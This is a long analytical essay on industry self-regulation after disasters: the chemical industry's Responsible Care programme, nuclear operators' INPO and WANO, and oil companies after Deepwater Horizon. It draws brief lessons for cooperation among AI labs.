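Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident, which suggests that investors did not treat membership as a mark of quality. Accidents at member firms did, however, come to do less harm to other companies. Barnett and King compare this to a wall that keeps a firm's own accidents in but doesn't keep other firms' accidents out. A company that joined was therefore paying to protect its competitors, including those that had not joined, and could expect the same from other members.

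### Reputation without cleaner conduct

The programme calmed investors even though its participants were no cleaner than other companies, possibly because it reassured the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertisements. It also ran an emergency "war room" and improved a service that connected rescue workers with experts on the chemicals involved. After touring a local Exxon plant, one city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Familiarity with a plant may make an accident there less alarming, as familiarity with trains does for train wrecks.

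Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member companies in 1995 that support this explanation. Some managers said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But nearly all the companies had involved their employees more in community relations, and many interviewees thought this was the programme's whole purpose. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so their evidence for reassurance is indirect. The combination of results troubles King, who is concerned that such programmes "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators", according to the Tuck School of Business.

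Another possibility is that members became safer in a way that pollution figures don't capture. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a reduction, but one is more than four times the other, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

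This makes the puzzle smaller, because Barnett and King measured investors' reactions to accidents, not to pollution. Fewer accidents would not by themselves reduce the harm each one does to other firms, but investors who believed members had become safer could reasonably treat an accident at one of them as bad luck, where they would once have seen a warning about the whole industry.

Companies also have more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys equipment, injures employees and attracts reporters, whereas emissions mostly harm people outside the plant and rarely make the news. A voluntary programme may work best on the risks that already worry its members. A similar programme among AI labs might do more to prevent break-ins, which embarrass the lab responsible, than to reduce harms that build up slowly and can't be traced to a particular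 model.

Reassurance and better safety could both have contributed, and share prices cannot show how much each did. For the same reason, a mild public reaction to a lab's failure would be poor evidence that the labs' shared safety norms were working.

### The move to outside checks

The association strengthened its oversight in stages, which Nash and Li and colleagues describe:

| Year | Change |
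|---|---|
| 1994 | Members could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including a local resident, to review their management systems |
| 1996 | The board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for putting all the codes into practice |
| 1998 | Each member had to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly |
| 2000 | The board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to all of them |
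| 2002 | The association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors |
| 2005 | Certification became compulsory, with the first round due by the end of 2007 |

About half the members had used the voluntary review by July 2000. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the reviewers' report and decided who could read it.

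By then the industry was also answering its academic critics. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox called his findings "a black eye for the chemical industry". Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, replied that the association had "significantly changed" the programme that year, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the article, he did not dispute the findings. A spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, said it believed in the programme's goals but could not give specifics about its own compliance.

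King gives the research considerable credit for the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. Changes in the law gave the association another reason to reform. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. A promise to do what the law already required had little value, and companies had begun to set themselves apart from the programme.

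Under the new system, accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting safety and environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but they do not require any particular level of emissions. An AI lab could hold a similar certificate for its testing procedures even if the tests missed dangerous behaviour.

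Researchers have found little clear benefit from certification. Li and colleagues followed 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at similar non-members, and found no significant effect. In a separate analysis of the same years, members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies. The early safety gains may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up. Li and colleagues suspect that certification added little because plants already had good reasons to prevent accidents.

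If that is right, certification should have made more difference to pollution, where those reasons are weaker. The results so far conflict. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues found that members' emissions stayed higher than non-members' from 1995 to 2010, and that certification did not significantly speed up the decline in members' emissions. Khanna and Vidovic worked on both projects, yet the accident paper, a few months later, cites the pollution research as evidence that members cut their emissions by more after certification. King is more hopeful, citing a 2005 study which found that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But certification became compulsory only that year, so the study cannot show what the auditors achieved.

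While the association was letting auditors in, it abolished its Public Advisory Panel, which had given outsiders a view of the programme. It closed the panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006. *Environmental Ethics*, written by someone who sat on the panel for seven years, concludes that self-regulation can achieve part of what government regulation does, and that a partial success is "not enough".

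## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, in the American nuclear industry's worst accident. Six weeks later the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, warned shareholders that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs. That December, the country's nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which visits their plants, grades them and tells their chief executives what is wrong. By comparison, chemical companies took about 20 years after Bhopal to make outside inspection compulsory.

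### Why one accident threatened every utility

Officials told Joseph Rees, for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that each nuclear utility used to behave like an "island unto itself". In Rees's account, the utilities united against the threat that unsafe operators posed to the rest of the industry. As the book's title suggests, each company's freedom to run its reactors depended on how other companies ran theirs.

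Much of the harm came through government. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, report that utilities cancelled several planned plants, safety rules became tighter, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, delayed its approval of newly completed plants. Each of these affected other utilities as well as General Public Utilities. A presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and also asked for stricter government standards.

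Whether investors punished the other utilities is less clear. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) covers 17 utilities that ran nuclear plants and 28 that had none, from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. Within a year, General Public Utilities' abnormal returns added up to about −122 percent, a total that can pass −100 because it is a sum of weekly shortfalls. Neither group of other utilities had a lasting abnormal loss, but their shares became nearly twice as volatile. The standard deviation of weekly returns rose from 1.08 to 2.10 percent in the nuclear group and from 1.01 to 1.93 percent in the non-nuclear group, while the wider market's rose from 1.90 to 2.11 percent.

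If fear of nuclear accidents had been the only cause, utilities without reactors should have been affected less. Investors may not have distinguished between utilities with and without reactors, or something else, such as the steep rise in interest rates at the time, may have affected all utilities. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, describe a "dramatic impact" on share returns throughout the industry, so researchers disagree even about whether the losses were industry-wide.

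A utility also had a statistical reason to care about other companies' plants. If each of $n$ sites has the same independent chance $p$ of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Once a nuclear company has made its own plant safe, most of the remaining danger lies at plants it doesn't control. The United States had 66 nuclear sites in 2011. If each had a 0.1 percent risk of an accident per year, an invented figure, the chance of an accident somewhere would be about 6.4 percent a year. A company that made its one site perfectly safe would lower this only to 6.3 percent, while halving the risk at the other 65 sites instead would lower it to 3.3 percent. An accident at its own plant would still cost the company far more than one elsewhere, as General Public Utilities discovered.

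### From the visit to the grade

In 2010 a US government commission considered INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and it described INPO's inspections in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO sent a team of about 20 to every site once every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. People on loan know how plants currently work, and they take what they learn back to their employers. INPO pays its permanent staff industry salaries, which a government agency can seldom do.

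A team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spent two weeks studying data from the plant, then two weeks on site examining operations, maintenance and engineering and watching crews deal with simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because a plant can satisfy one without changing its habits. The team took another week to write its report and could spend one more going through it with INPO's president. The plant then had to put in writing what it would do about each problem. If a finding could help other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without the plant's name.

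INPO also gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each November, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

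In the private session, a poorly performing utility faced people who would suffer from its next accident and knew enough to recognise an excuse. One chief executive said the session focused "the whole top level of the utility industry" on that company. The other utilities could also offer to lend it staff. Responsible Care had no comparable session in its early years.

Insurance added financial pressure. Utilities insure their plants against on-site damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, so they share the cost of one another's claims. The company charges less to insure sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover anyway. No utility has tried to leave, so membership is voluntary mainly in name.

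The NRC has a background role. INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants, and its inspectors can read INPO's reports. But Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NRC inspectors were not to keep these reports or base enforcement on them. The NRC inspects plants independently and can close them. A separate GAO review counted five operating plants that the NRC had shut in 25 years, and found that the NRC had let others with similar problems keep running. A utility with a bad INPO grade therefore had reason to fear the NRC, but could also hope that it would let the plant stay open.

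### The Peach Bottom case

In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric, an INPO member that ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, would not heed INPO's warnings. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a confidential history of these warnings, and Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988). The table combines Pate's history with the account in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

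| Date | What INPO did in private | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 to January 1985 | Told the chief executive that performance was declining | |
| June 1985 | | Saw an operator apparently asleep and held an enforcement conference |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Inspected early and gave the lowest grade, 5 | |
| April to June 1986 | Made a follow-up visit; Pate met the chief executive | Issued a critical assessment and proposed a fine |
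| October to November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Lowered the grade to 5 again | Rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting |

INPO was frank about Peach Bottom from the start. After the 1984 visit, it told the chief executive of a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to correct poor work. It added that plant managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they enforced high standards. A year later, Pate called standards at the station "unacceptably low". When the company's leaders reacted defensively, he sent the chief executive a special letter. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating for more than a year after receiving one.

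Pate's own account does not support the same source's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to make the control-room crews more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that failed, to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the shutdown on March 31, 1987. INPO had noticed bad attitudes and weak supervision but apparently not how common the sleeping was. Crews probably behave better when visitors are in the room, even expert ones.

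After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO to form a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. In the plan, the company put most of the blame on the plant, whereas Pate and the panel blamed head office. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to nuclear management had not changed. When INPO's inspectors presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

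In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation of operators sleeping. The chief operating officer resisted until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right" to the facts. INPO's reviewer found a seven-inch stack of interview records but no written analysis. Witnesses said that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights, and that everybody in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

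In a letter the next month, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also objected that the company had removed operators and plant managers but held nobody at head office accountable for the failure. He asked it to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, all of whom could put pressure on the company.

When forwarding the letter, Austin told the NRC that it raised "no new substantive issues". By mid-March, however, the company had a new president and the chief executive had announced his retirement. The new head of nuclear operations had been working there on loan from another utility (NRC, 1988), so the industry had both criticized the company and supplied one of its new leaders. The outgoing chief executive kept a seat on the board (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). His successor told the NRC in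 April that the shutdown had been necessary (NRC, *Meeting Summary*, 1988). The company also decided not to contest a record fine of $1.25 million (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). By March 1989, about half of its new managers had come from outside (NRC papers filed with Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) says that Philadelphia Electric responded fully only after "considerable prodding" from the regulator and other outside organisations. INPO had identified the right problem early and held the right people responsible, but more than two years of its private warnings did not persuade managers who could keep selling electricity. Its criticism carried more weight once the plant was shut and the directors needed a way to reopen it. Like Philadelphia Electric before the shutdown,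 an AI lab that received a private warning from its peers could disagree for as long as nobody could stop it.

### Disowning a reactor and admitting its operators

On April 26, 1986, while INPO was still pressing Philadelphia Electric, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Western operators disowned its design. The reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, which made a runaway reaction possible, and it lacked the full containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. Outside engineers could confirm both differences, so Western operators had a better case than a chemical company that claimed to be nothing like Union Carbide.

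American investors seem to have accepted the argument that Chernobyl's Soviet design set it apart from Western plants. In some studies, the utilities with the most nuclear capacity had the largest falls in share price after Three Mile Island, but not after Chernobyl. Voters were harder to persuade. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its plants, although none of them used the Soviet design.

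The argument about design also left out the operators. Chernobyl's crew had been running a badly planned test with safety systems switched off. At Peach Bottom, witnesses told the company's investigators that operators treated written procedures only as guidelines. A Western utility whose crews ignored the rules could still say truthfully that its reactors would not explode as Chernobyl's had, but saying so gave nobody a reason to check the crews.

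The industry's other response dealt with operators. In 1989, companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members report incidents to one another and send staff to review one another's plants. Soviet operators joined on equal terms. Western companies had seen how much an accident abroad could harm them. They could not close the remaining Soviet reactors, but membership gave them a way to see inside the plants. Soviet engineers may also have found it easier to take criticism from people who did the same job than from foreign governments.

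INPO's motive for helping WANO is still partly self-protection. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that INPO wants to reduce the risk of poor performance anywhere affecting its own members' plants. WANO has continued to operate since the Soviet Union collapsed, though politics still affects who works with whom. Several utilities have moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

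It is hard to say how much safer WANO made the Soviet plants. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the Chernobyl type, but that work depended more on designers and governments than on visiting operators. WANO also lacks much of INPO's strength because no single insurer or regulator backs it. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, describe it as an advisory body. They expect differences between countries' laws, policies and priorities to make INPO's model hard to extend abroad.

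### What the reviewers missed at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a member of WANO. Blandford and May conclude that people had anticipated such a flood but disregarded the possibility, and that failures in siting, design and response made the accident much worse.

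A 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France had already given warning of the danger flooding posed to nuclear plants, although it caused no release of radioactivity. People described both floods as once-in-a-thousand-years events. Blandford and May consider that description misleading because there are many plants and each runs for decades. If 200 sites each faced an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of flooding per year, the earlier formula gives about an 18 percent chance that at least one would flood in any given year.

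WANO's reviewers mostly compared how a plant was run with good practice elsewhere. Their task largely excluded judging whether its sea wall was high enough. After the Fukushima accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency planning, severe accidents and some aspects of design.

The NRC had made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when it sent teams to examine how plants were managed. One team inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984 but did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled its feedwater system. According to GAO, the NRC then switched to inspections that also examined the hardware. NRC staff had considered INPO's evaluations similar to the earlier management inspections, though more comprehensive. Inspectors who find that a plant is well run can easily conclude that it is safe, even if it is exposed to a larger wave than its designers planned for.

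Cost also mattered. Blandford and May found that, after past accidents, companies were more willing to adopt lessons that made plants more efficient, such as better operating procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending against an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. Peers can easily recommend a practice that has saved them money, but they would find it more awkward to demand an expensive sea wall if they have accepted similar risks at home. Staff lent by one AI lab to inspect another might find it similarly awkward to criticise a weakness that every lab shares.

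The problems the reviews had missed also harmed the other members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Fukushima halted the nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States. The accident also led Germany to phase out nuclear power.

### The case against secrecy

INPO's reports and grades are confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot find out that its operator's peers think it is badly run. In 1986, Peach Bottom's neighbours could not find out its grade, although the company's chief executive and its insurer could.

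INPO defended this confidentiality to GAO by arguing that publication would make employees less candid. It also argued that a utility that had to answer to the public would protect itself and aim only to meet the legal minimum, while INPO wanted it to do better. A federal court accepted a related argument in 1990, finding that the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO.

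Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry through those private reports. One of these notices would have covered relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants. The utilities received INPO's warning, but the public did not learn that the fault might exist elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done. Plants still had to report individual events publicly, so the secrecy concealed INPO's analysis more than the events.

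A watchdog group later obtained INPO's reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. The group found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Another group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

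Blandford and May still consider INPO a good balance between openness and privacy. There is a strong case for keeping inspectors' conversations with employees private, but a weaker one for hiding the lowest grades. Philadelphia Electric's leaders were defensive even though nobody outside was watching, so confidentiality did not produce the candour that was supposed to justify it. INPO could keep its interviews private and still publish a grade if a plant failed to improve within a fixed time. Some utilities might then tell INPO less, but a utility that has ignored a year of warnings isn't cooperating much anyway.

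### Did it work only because utilities barely competed?

In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an engineer could explain a mistake to another utility without losing his employer any customers. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a competitive industry could copy INPO. Antitrust law adds to the doubt, since rivals who meet privately to discuss one another's performance may attract suspicion.

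INPO survived competition among utilities. Many states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, yet as of April 2026 every US utility with a nuclear plant was a member, according to Camacho. Membership also saves utilities money. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

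But these utilities had been cooperating for nearly 20 years before they had to compete, and the insurer gave them a strong reason not to leave. They also compete on price, since electricity is the same whoever makes it. A utility can tell others how it maintains a pump without giving away what it sells. A company that sells a new reactor design has more to hide, which is why, Place told Gallier, INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with developers. Frontier labs are more like these developers than like the utilities of 1979.

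### The start-ups that have not joined

By 2026 dozens of companies wanted to build reactors in the United States, many founded by technology entrepreneurs and most with no experience of building one. In April, Camacho reported that several were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies the Department of Energy had chosen for a programme to get new reactors running quickly, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

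Of the other eight companies, Oklo told Camacho that it hoped to join within the year, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might. Two replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, and that it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. The concern is reasonable because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. But a company that adopts INPO's practices without its inspections judges its own compliance, as the early members of Responsible Care did.

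Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, gave Camacho a less flattering explanation. Start-ups want to make money and question anything that doesn't directly help them do so. They also haven't seen INPO make plants more reliable, so they are more likely to see it as red tape. The utilities that founded INPO had just watched one of their own nearly go bankrupt. Start-ups may know that history, but unlike the established utilities, they have no operating plants to lose if another company has an accident. Place warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if newcomers stayed out of INPO.

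INPO was trying to persuade newcomers before pressuring them. It had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, was in early talks with another five, and had invited newcomers onto a committee that could influence how INPO works. Insurers may help later, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. But many of the start-ups had only designs on paper, so they had little to insure.

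New plants that follow the NRC's usual licensing routes must have accredited training programmes, which brings them into contact with INPO. The Department of Energy authorises the reactors in its own programme, and in January Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what to do about them. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is some reason to trust utilities that INPO has inspected for decades, but it doesn't apply to a company that has never run a reactor and has not let INPO in.

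## Oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig above it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf. Several chemical executives had described the Bhopal disaster as a problem for their whole industry, but eight weeks after the blowout, the heads of four of BP's biggest rivals told Congress that BP's well was an exception.

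### What the rivals said about BP's well

*Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013) is the official transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing on June 15, 2010. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil testified there that the blowout was "a dramatic departure from the industry norm". He wanted to know what had happened at this well that had not happened at 14,000 other deepwater wells.

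The day before, two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, had released a letter about shortcuts BP appeared to have taken. When Waxman asked the executives about it, Tillerson replied, "We would not have drilled the well the way they did." Marvin Odum of Shell and James Mulva of ConocoPhillips gave similar answers, and John Watson of Chevron named parts of the design his company would have changed.

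They objected mainly to the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well. BP had run a single string of casing from the top of the well to the bottom. This left an open gap around the pipe, so if the cement at the bottom failed, only a seal at the wellhead would hold back the gas. BP's own review had instead recommended hanging a shorter pipe from the casing already in the well and then connecting it to the top. Tillerson added that ExxonMobil would have used a different cement, tested it before removing the heavy mud that keeps gas down, and locked the seal in place.

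Naming specific differences was a better way to disown a rival than a bare denial. The experiments on spillover suggest that a competitor should explain a relevant difference, and the executives named several that engineers could assess. They also risked little by agreeing with criticisms that Congress had already published. But they had the benefit of hindsight. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas, compared the discussion to a radio phone-in after a football defeat, with every caller sure of what the coach should have done. Tillerson, Watson and Odum also acknowledged that they did not have all the facts.

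The Los Angeles Times' *‘We would not have drilled the way they did,’ ExxonMobil says* (2010) reported that the executives were also trying to stave off limits on drilling, new regulations and higher taxes.

The four companies disowned BP's decisions at the hearing, but they were also helping it deal with the consequences. Chevron had sent experts, and Shell had let the emergency teams use its training centre near New Orleans as a base. Lamar McKay, the head of BP America, told the hearing that all four had been "tremendously supportive".

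### The copied response plans

The committee had asked all five companies for their Gulf oil spill response plans. The companies had submitted these plans to the government when they applied for drilling permits, and the same small Texas contractor had written all five, according to the Press Herald. Each plan was more than 500 pages long. Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, said that the covers were different colours but 90 percent of the content was identical.

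The plans even contained the same mistakes. Four of them, including BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three gave a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005. Waxman displayed the passages on how BP and ExxonMobil would stop an underwater blowout. Both companies promised to "assemble a team of technical experts", and the wording was almost the same apart from the company's name.

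The companies had also made similar promises about the size of spill they could handle. BP said it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, yet it was failing to cope with a leak of about 40,000. Courthouse News reports figures of 200,000 for Chevron and Shell, 166,000 for ExxonMobil and 40,000 for ConocoPhillips. All five relied on the same contractor for equipment and the same store of chemicals for breaking up oil.

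Tillerson admitted that the walruses were an embarrassment but defended the similarity of the companies' plans. Oil companies share boats, floating barriers and skimmers, he said, so "what we really should have is a unified plan". Sharing equipment is a sensible way to organise an emergency service, but it also meant that ExxonMobil would have fought a spill with the same resources that were failing BP. When Stupak pressed him, Tillerson conceded that when such spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them". Stupak suggested that the next blowout could be ExxonMobil's, and Tillerson replied that it would not be "if we follow our practices and procedures".

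The copied plans did not disprove what the executives had said about the well, because a company can prepare badly for a blowout and still be much less likely to have one. But Waxman found it hard to share the companies' confidence after reading their plans, and a company that lists a dead man as an emergency contact gives outsiders some reason to wonder what else it has overlooked. The public had to worry about both how likely a blowout was and how much damage it would do. If ExxonMobil's wells were half as likely to blow out as BP's but each blowout did the same damage, an ExxonMobil well would still pose half as much risk as a BP well.

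In the earlier payoff example, a lab does better to search its own records before it blames a rival. Chevron did something like this after the accident. Watson testified that the company had examined its blowout plans and reviewed its drilling practices, and had found the practices safe. But he also had to agree that walruses did not belong in its spill plan. Such a search is only useful if it covers the faults that critics will look for.

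### Why blaming BP did not protect the others

By the time of the hearing, President Obama had already imposed a six-month moratorium on work at all 33 deepwater drilling rigs in the Gulf, so disowning BP could at best shorten it. Tillerson argued that the moratorium was broader and longer than necessary because government inspectors had checked every deepwater rig and found no deficiencies of concern. Drilling a typical deepwater well cost about $1 million a day, and he and Watson said they would move rigs and staff elsewhere if they could not use them in the Gulf.

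The presidential commission that investigated the spill later acknowledged that the moratorium had shut down rigs "not implicated in the BP spill". But the companies depended on the same spill-response equipment, which was a reason to stop even a well-run rig. Mike Doyle, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, told the hearing that the government could not handle a second spill while it was dealing with BP's. A safer casing design made a second spill less likely, but the boats needed to respond to one were still in use on the first.

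Insurers also raised their prices for other companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission's chapter on the industry, cites early reports of increases of 15 to 25 percent in shallow water and up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs. Federal law limited an offshore company's liability for damages to $75 million in most cases. Congress considered raising the limit to as much as $10 billion or abolishing it, but the effort stalled because smaller companies feared they could not afford the insurance. Concern for small operators therefore seems to have done more to protect the industry from a higher limit than any belief that BP was an exception.

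In January 2011 the commission's seven members agreed unanimously that no single rogue company had caused the spill (Lavelle, 2011, *The Next Oil Spill*). They concluded that "the root causes are systemic" and that such a disaster might well happen again without major reform, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

BP's rivals had some grounds for singling it out. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, its pipeline in Alaska had leaked badly a year later, and the commission called its safety lapses "chronic". But two contractors that worked across the industry also made serious mistakes at the well. Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and workers from Transocean, which owned the rig, failed to monitor the well properly.

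The commission also looked beyond this well. Companies had reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, some at Shell and Chevron wells. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. BP itself reportedly had an excellent recent record of drilling in the Gulf before the blowout, so a rival's good record there was limited reassurance.

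*Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, director for exploration and production at the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, accusing the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" after studying only one accident. The objection has some merit, because the 79 accidents and the death rates don't show that ExxonMobil would have made BP's choices. But they do show that other companies also had serious accidents and that companies could operate more safely than they did in the Gulf.

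In its recommendations, the Oil Spill Commission warned that blaming "one bad actor" encourages the same complacency that led to the accident. The response plans support this argument against blame, introduced at the beginning of the report. If Congress had accepted that BP was simply reckless, the other companies would have had little reason to replace plans that did not work.

The rivals' criticism was still useful because they had described better practices under oath, and Barton proposed turning such practices into regulations if the investigation supported them. Chevron also tested cement for the commission, which called the tests "critical" to its investigation. A rival with the right expertise can help more by testing a failed component than by saying it would have chosen a different one.

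The case supports only the conclusion that disowning a rival can easily fail when the accuser shares the fault and outsiders can check. Legislators could check easily because the companies had already put their plans in writing. The case does not show that disowning would have failed if the plans had been secret, or if the other companies had prepared properly. It also does not show how much worse the rivals would have fared if they had defended BP.

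### What the rivals built together

The four companies disowned BP, but they were also working on the weakness they shared with it. Watson told the hearing that industry task forces were already studying how to control underwater wells and clean up spills. In July 2010, the four founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to equipment that could capture oil from a blown-out well. BP later announced that it would join, and other companies operating in the Gulf could become members or pay for access.

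The founders intended the system to start moving within 24 hours, be working within weeks, and capture up to 100,000 barrels a day at depths of up to 10,000 feet. This was a practical answer to Tillerson's admission that companies were poorly equipped for a blowout. But the commission pointed out that companies could already drill in deeper water, and that the system could not deal with a rig that had collapsed on top of its well, as happened in the Gulf in 1979. The commission also saw no clear plan to keep improving the equipment. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the industry had promised to fund research into cleaning up oil, then let the promise lapse as memories of the spill faded.

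The commission also wanted the companies to work together to prevent blowouts. It recommended an independent safety institute modelled on INPO, whose auditors would examine each company's practices. Companies would compare their results at annual meetings and report them to their boards and insurers. After five years, an outside body would assess the institute. If it had improved safety, the government might make membership a condition of offshore drilling, which it could do because the seabed is public property.

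Tillerson thought the industry could borrow some of INPO's principles, but drilling companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants and keep moving to new locations. Michael Bromwich, the head of the offshore regulator, warned that inspections might reveal confidential technology to competitors. These objections apply much more to inspections than to shared containment equipment. A company can help pay for that equipment without letting a rival's engineers onto its rigs, which may be why the companies agreed on it so quickly. AI labs might likewise find it easier to share tools for responding to a break-in than to inspect one another.

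### The Center for Offshore Safety

The commission insisted that API should not run the institute, because API was the industry's chief lobbyist. API had spent years resisting a rule requiring offshore companies to have a complete system for managing safety. At the hearing, John Dingell, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, asked the executives whether they would support the rule. Tillerson said he would have to look at the details. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could easily reach.

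In March 2011, two months after the commission published its report, API's board endorsed a Center for Offshore Safety, which API would run for companies that operate in deep water (Petroleum News, *API endorses Center for Offshore Safety*, 2011). *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (McIntyre, 2011) reports that API answered concerns about independence by placing the Center under its standards and certification arm, which had separate funding and regular outside audits. SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety* notes that API and its members funded the Center and that its first executive director had spent 40 years at Shell. Neither fact is disqualifying, since INPO also depends on its industry for money and experienced staff. The commission objected instead that an organisation that lobbies against safety rules cannot credibly police safety.

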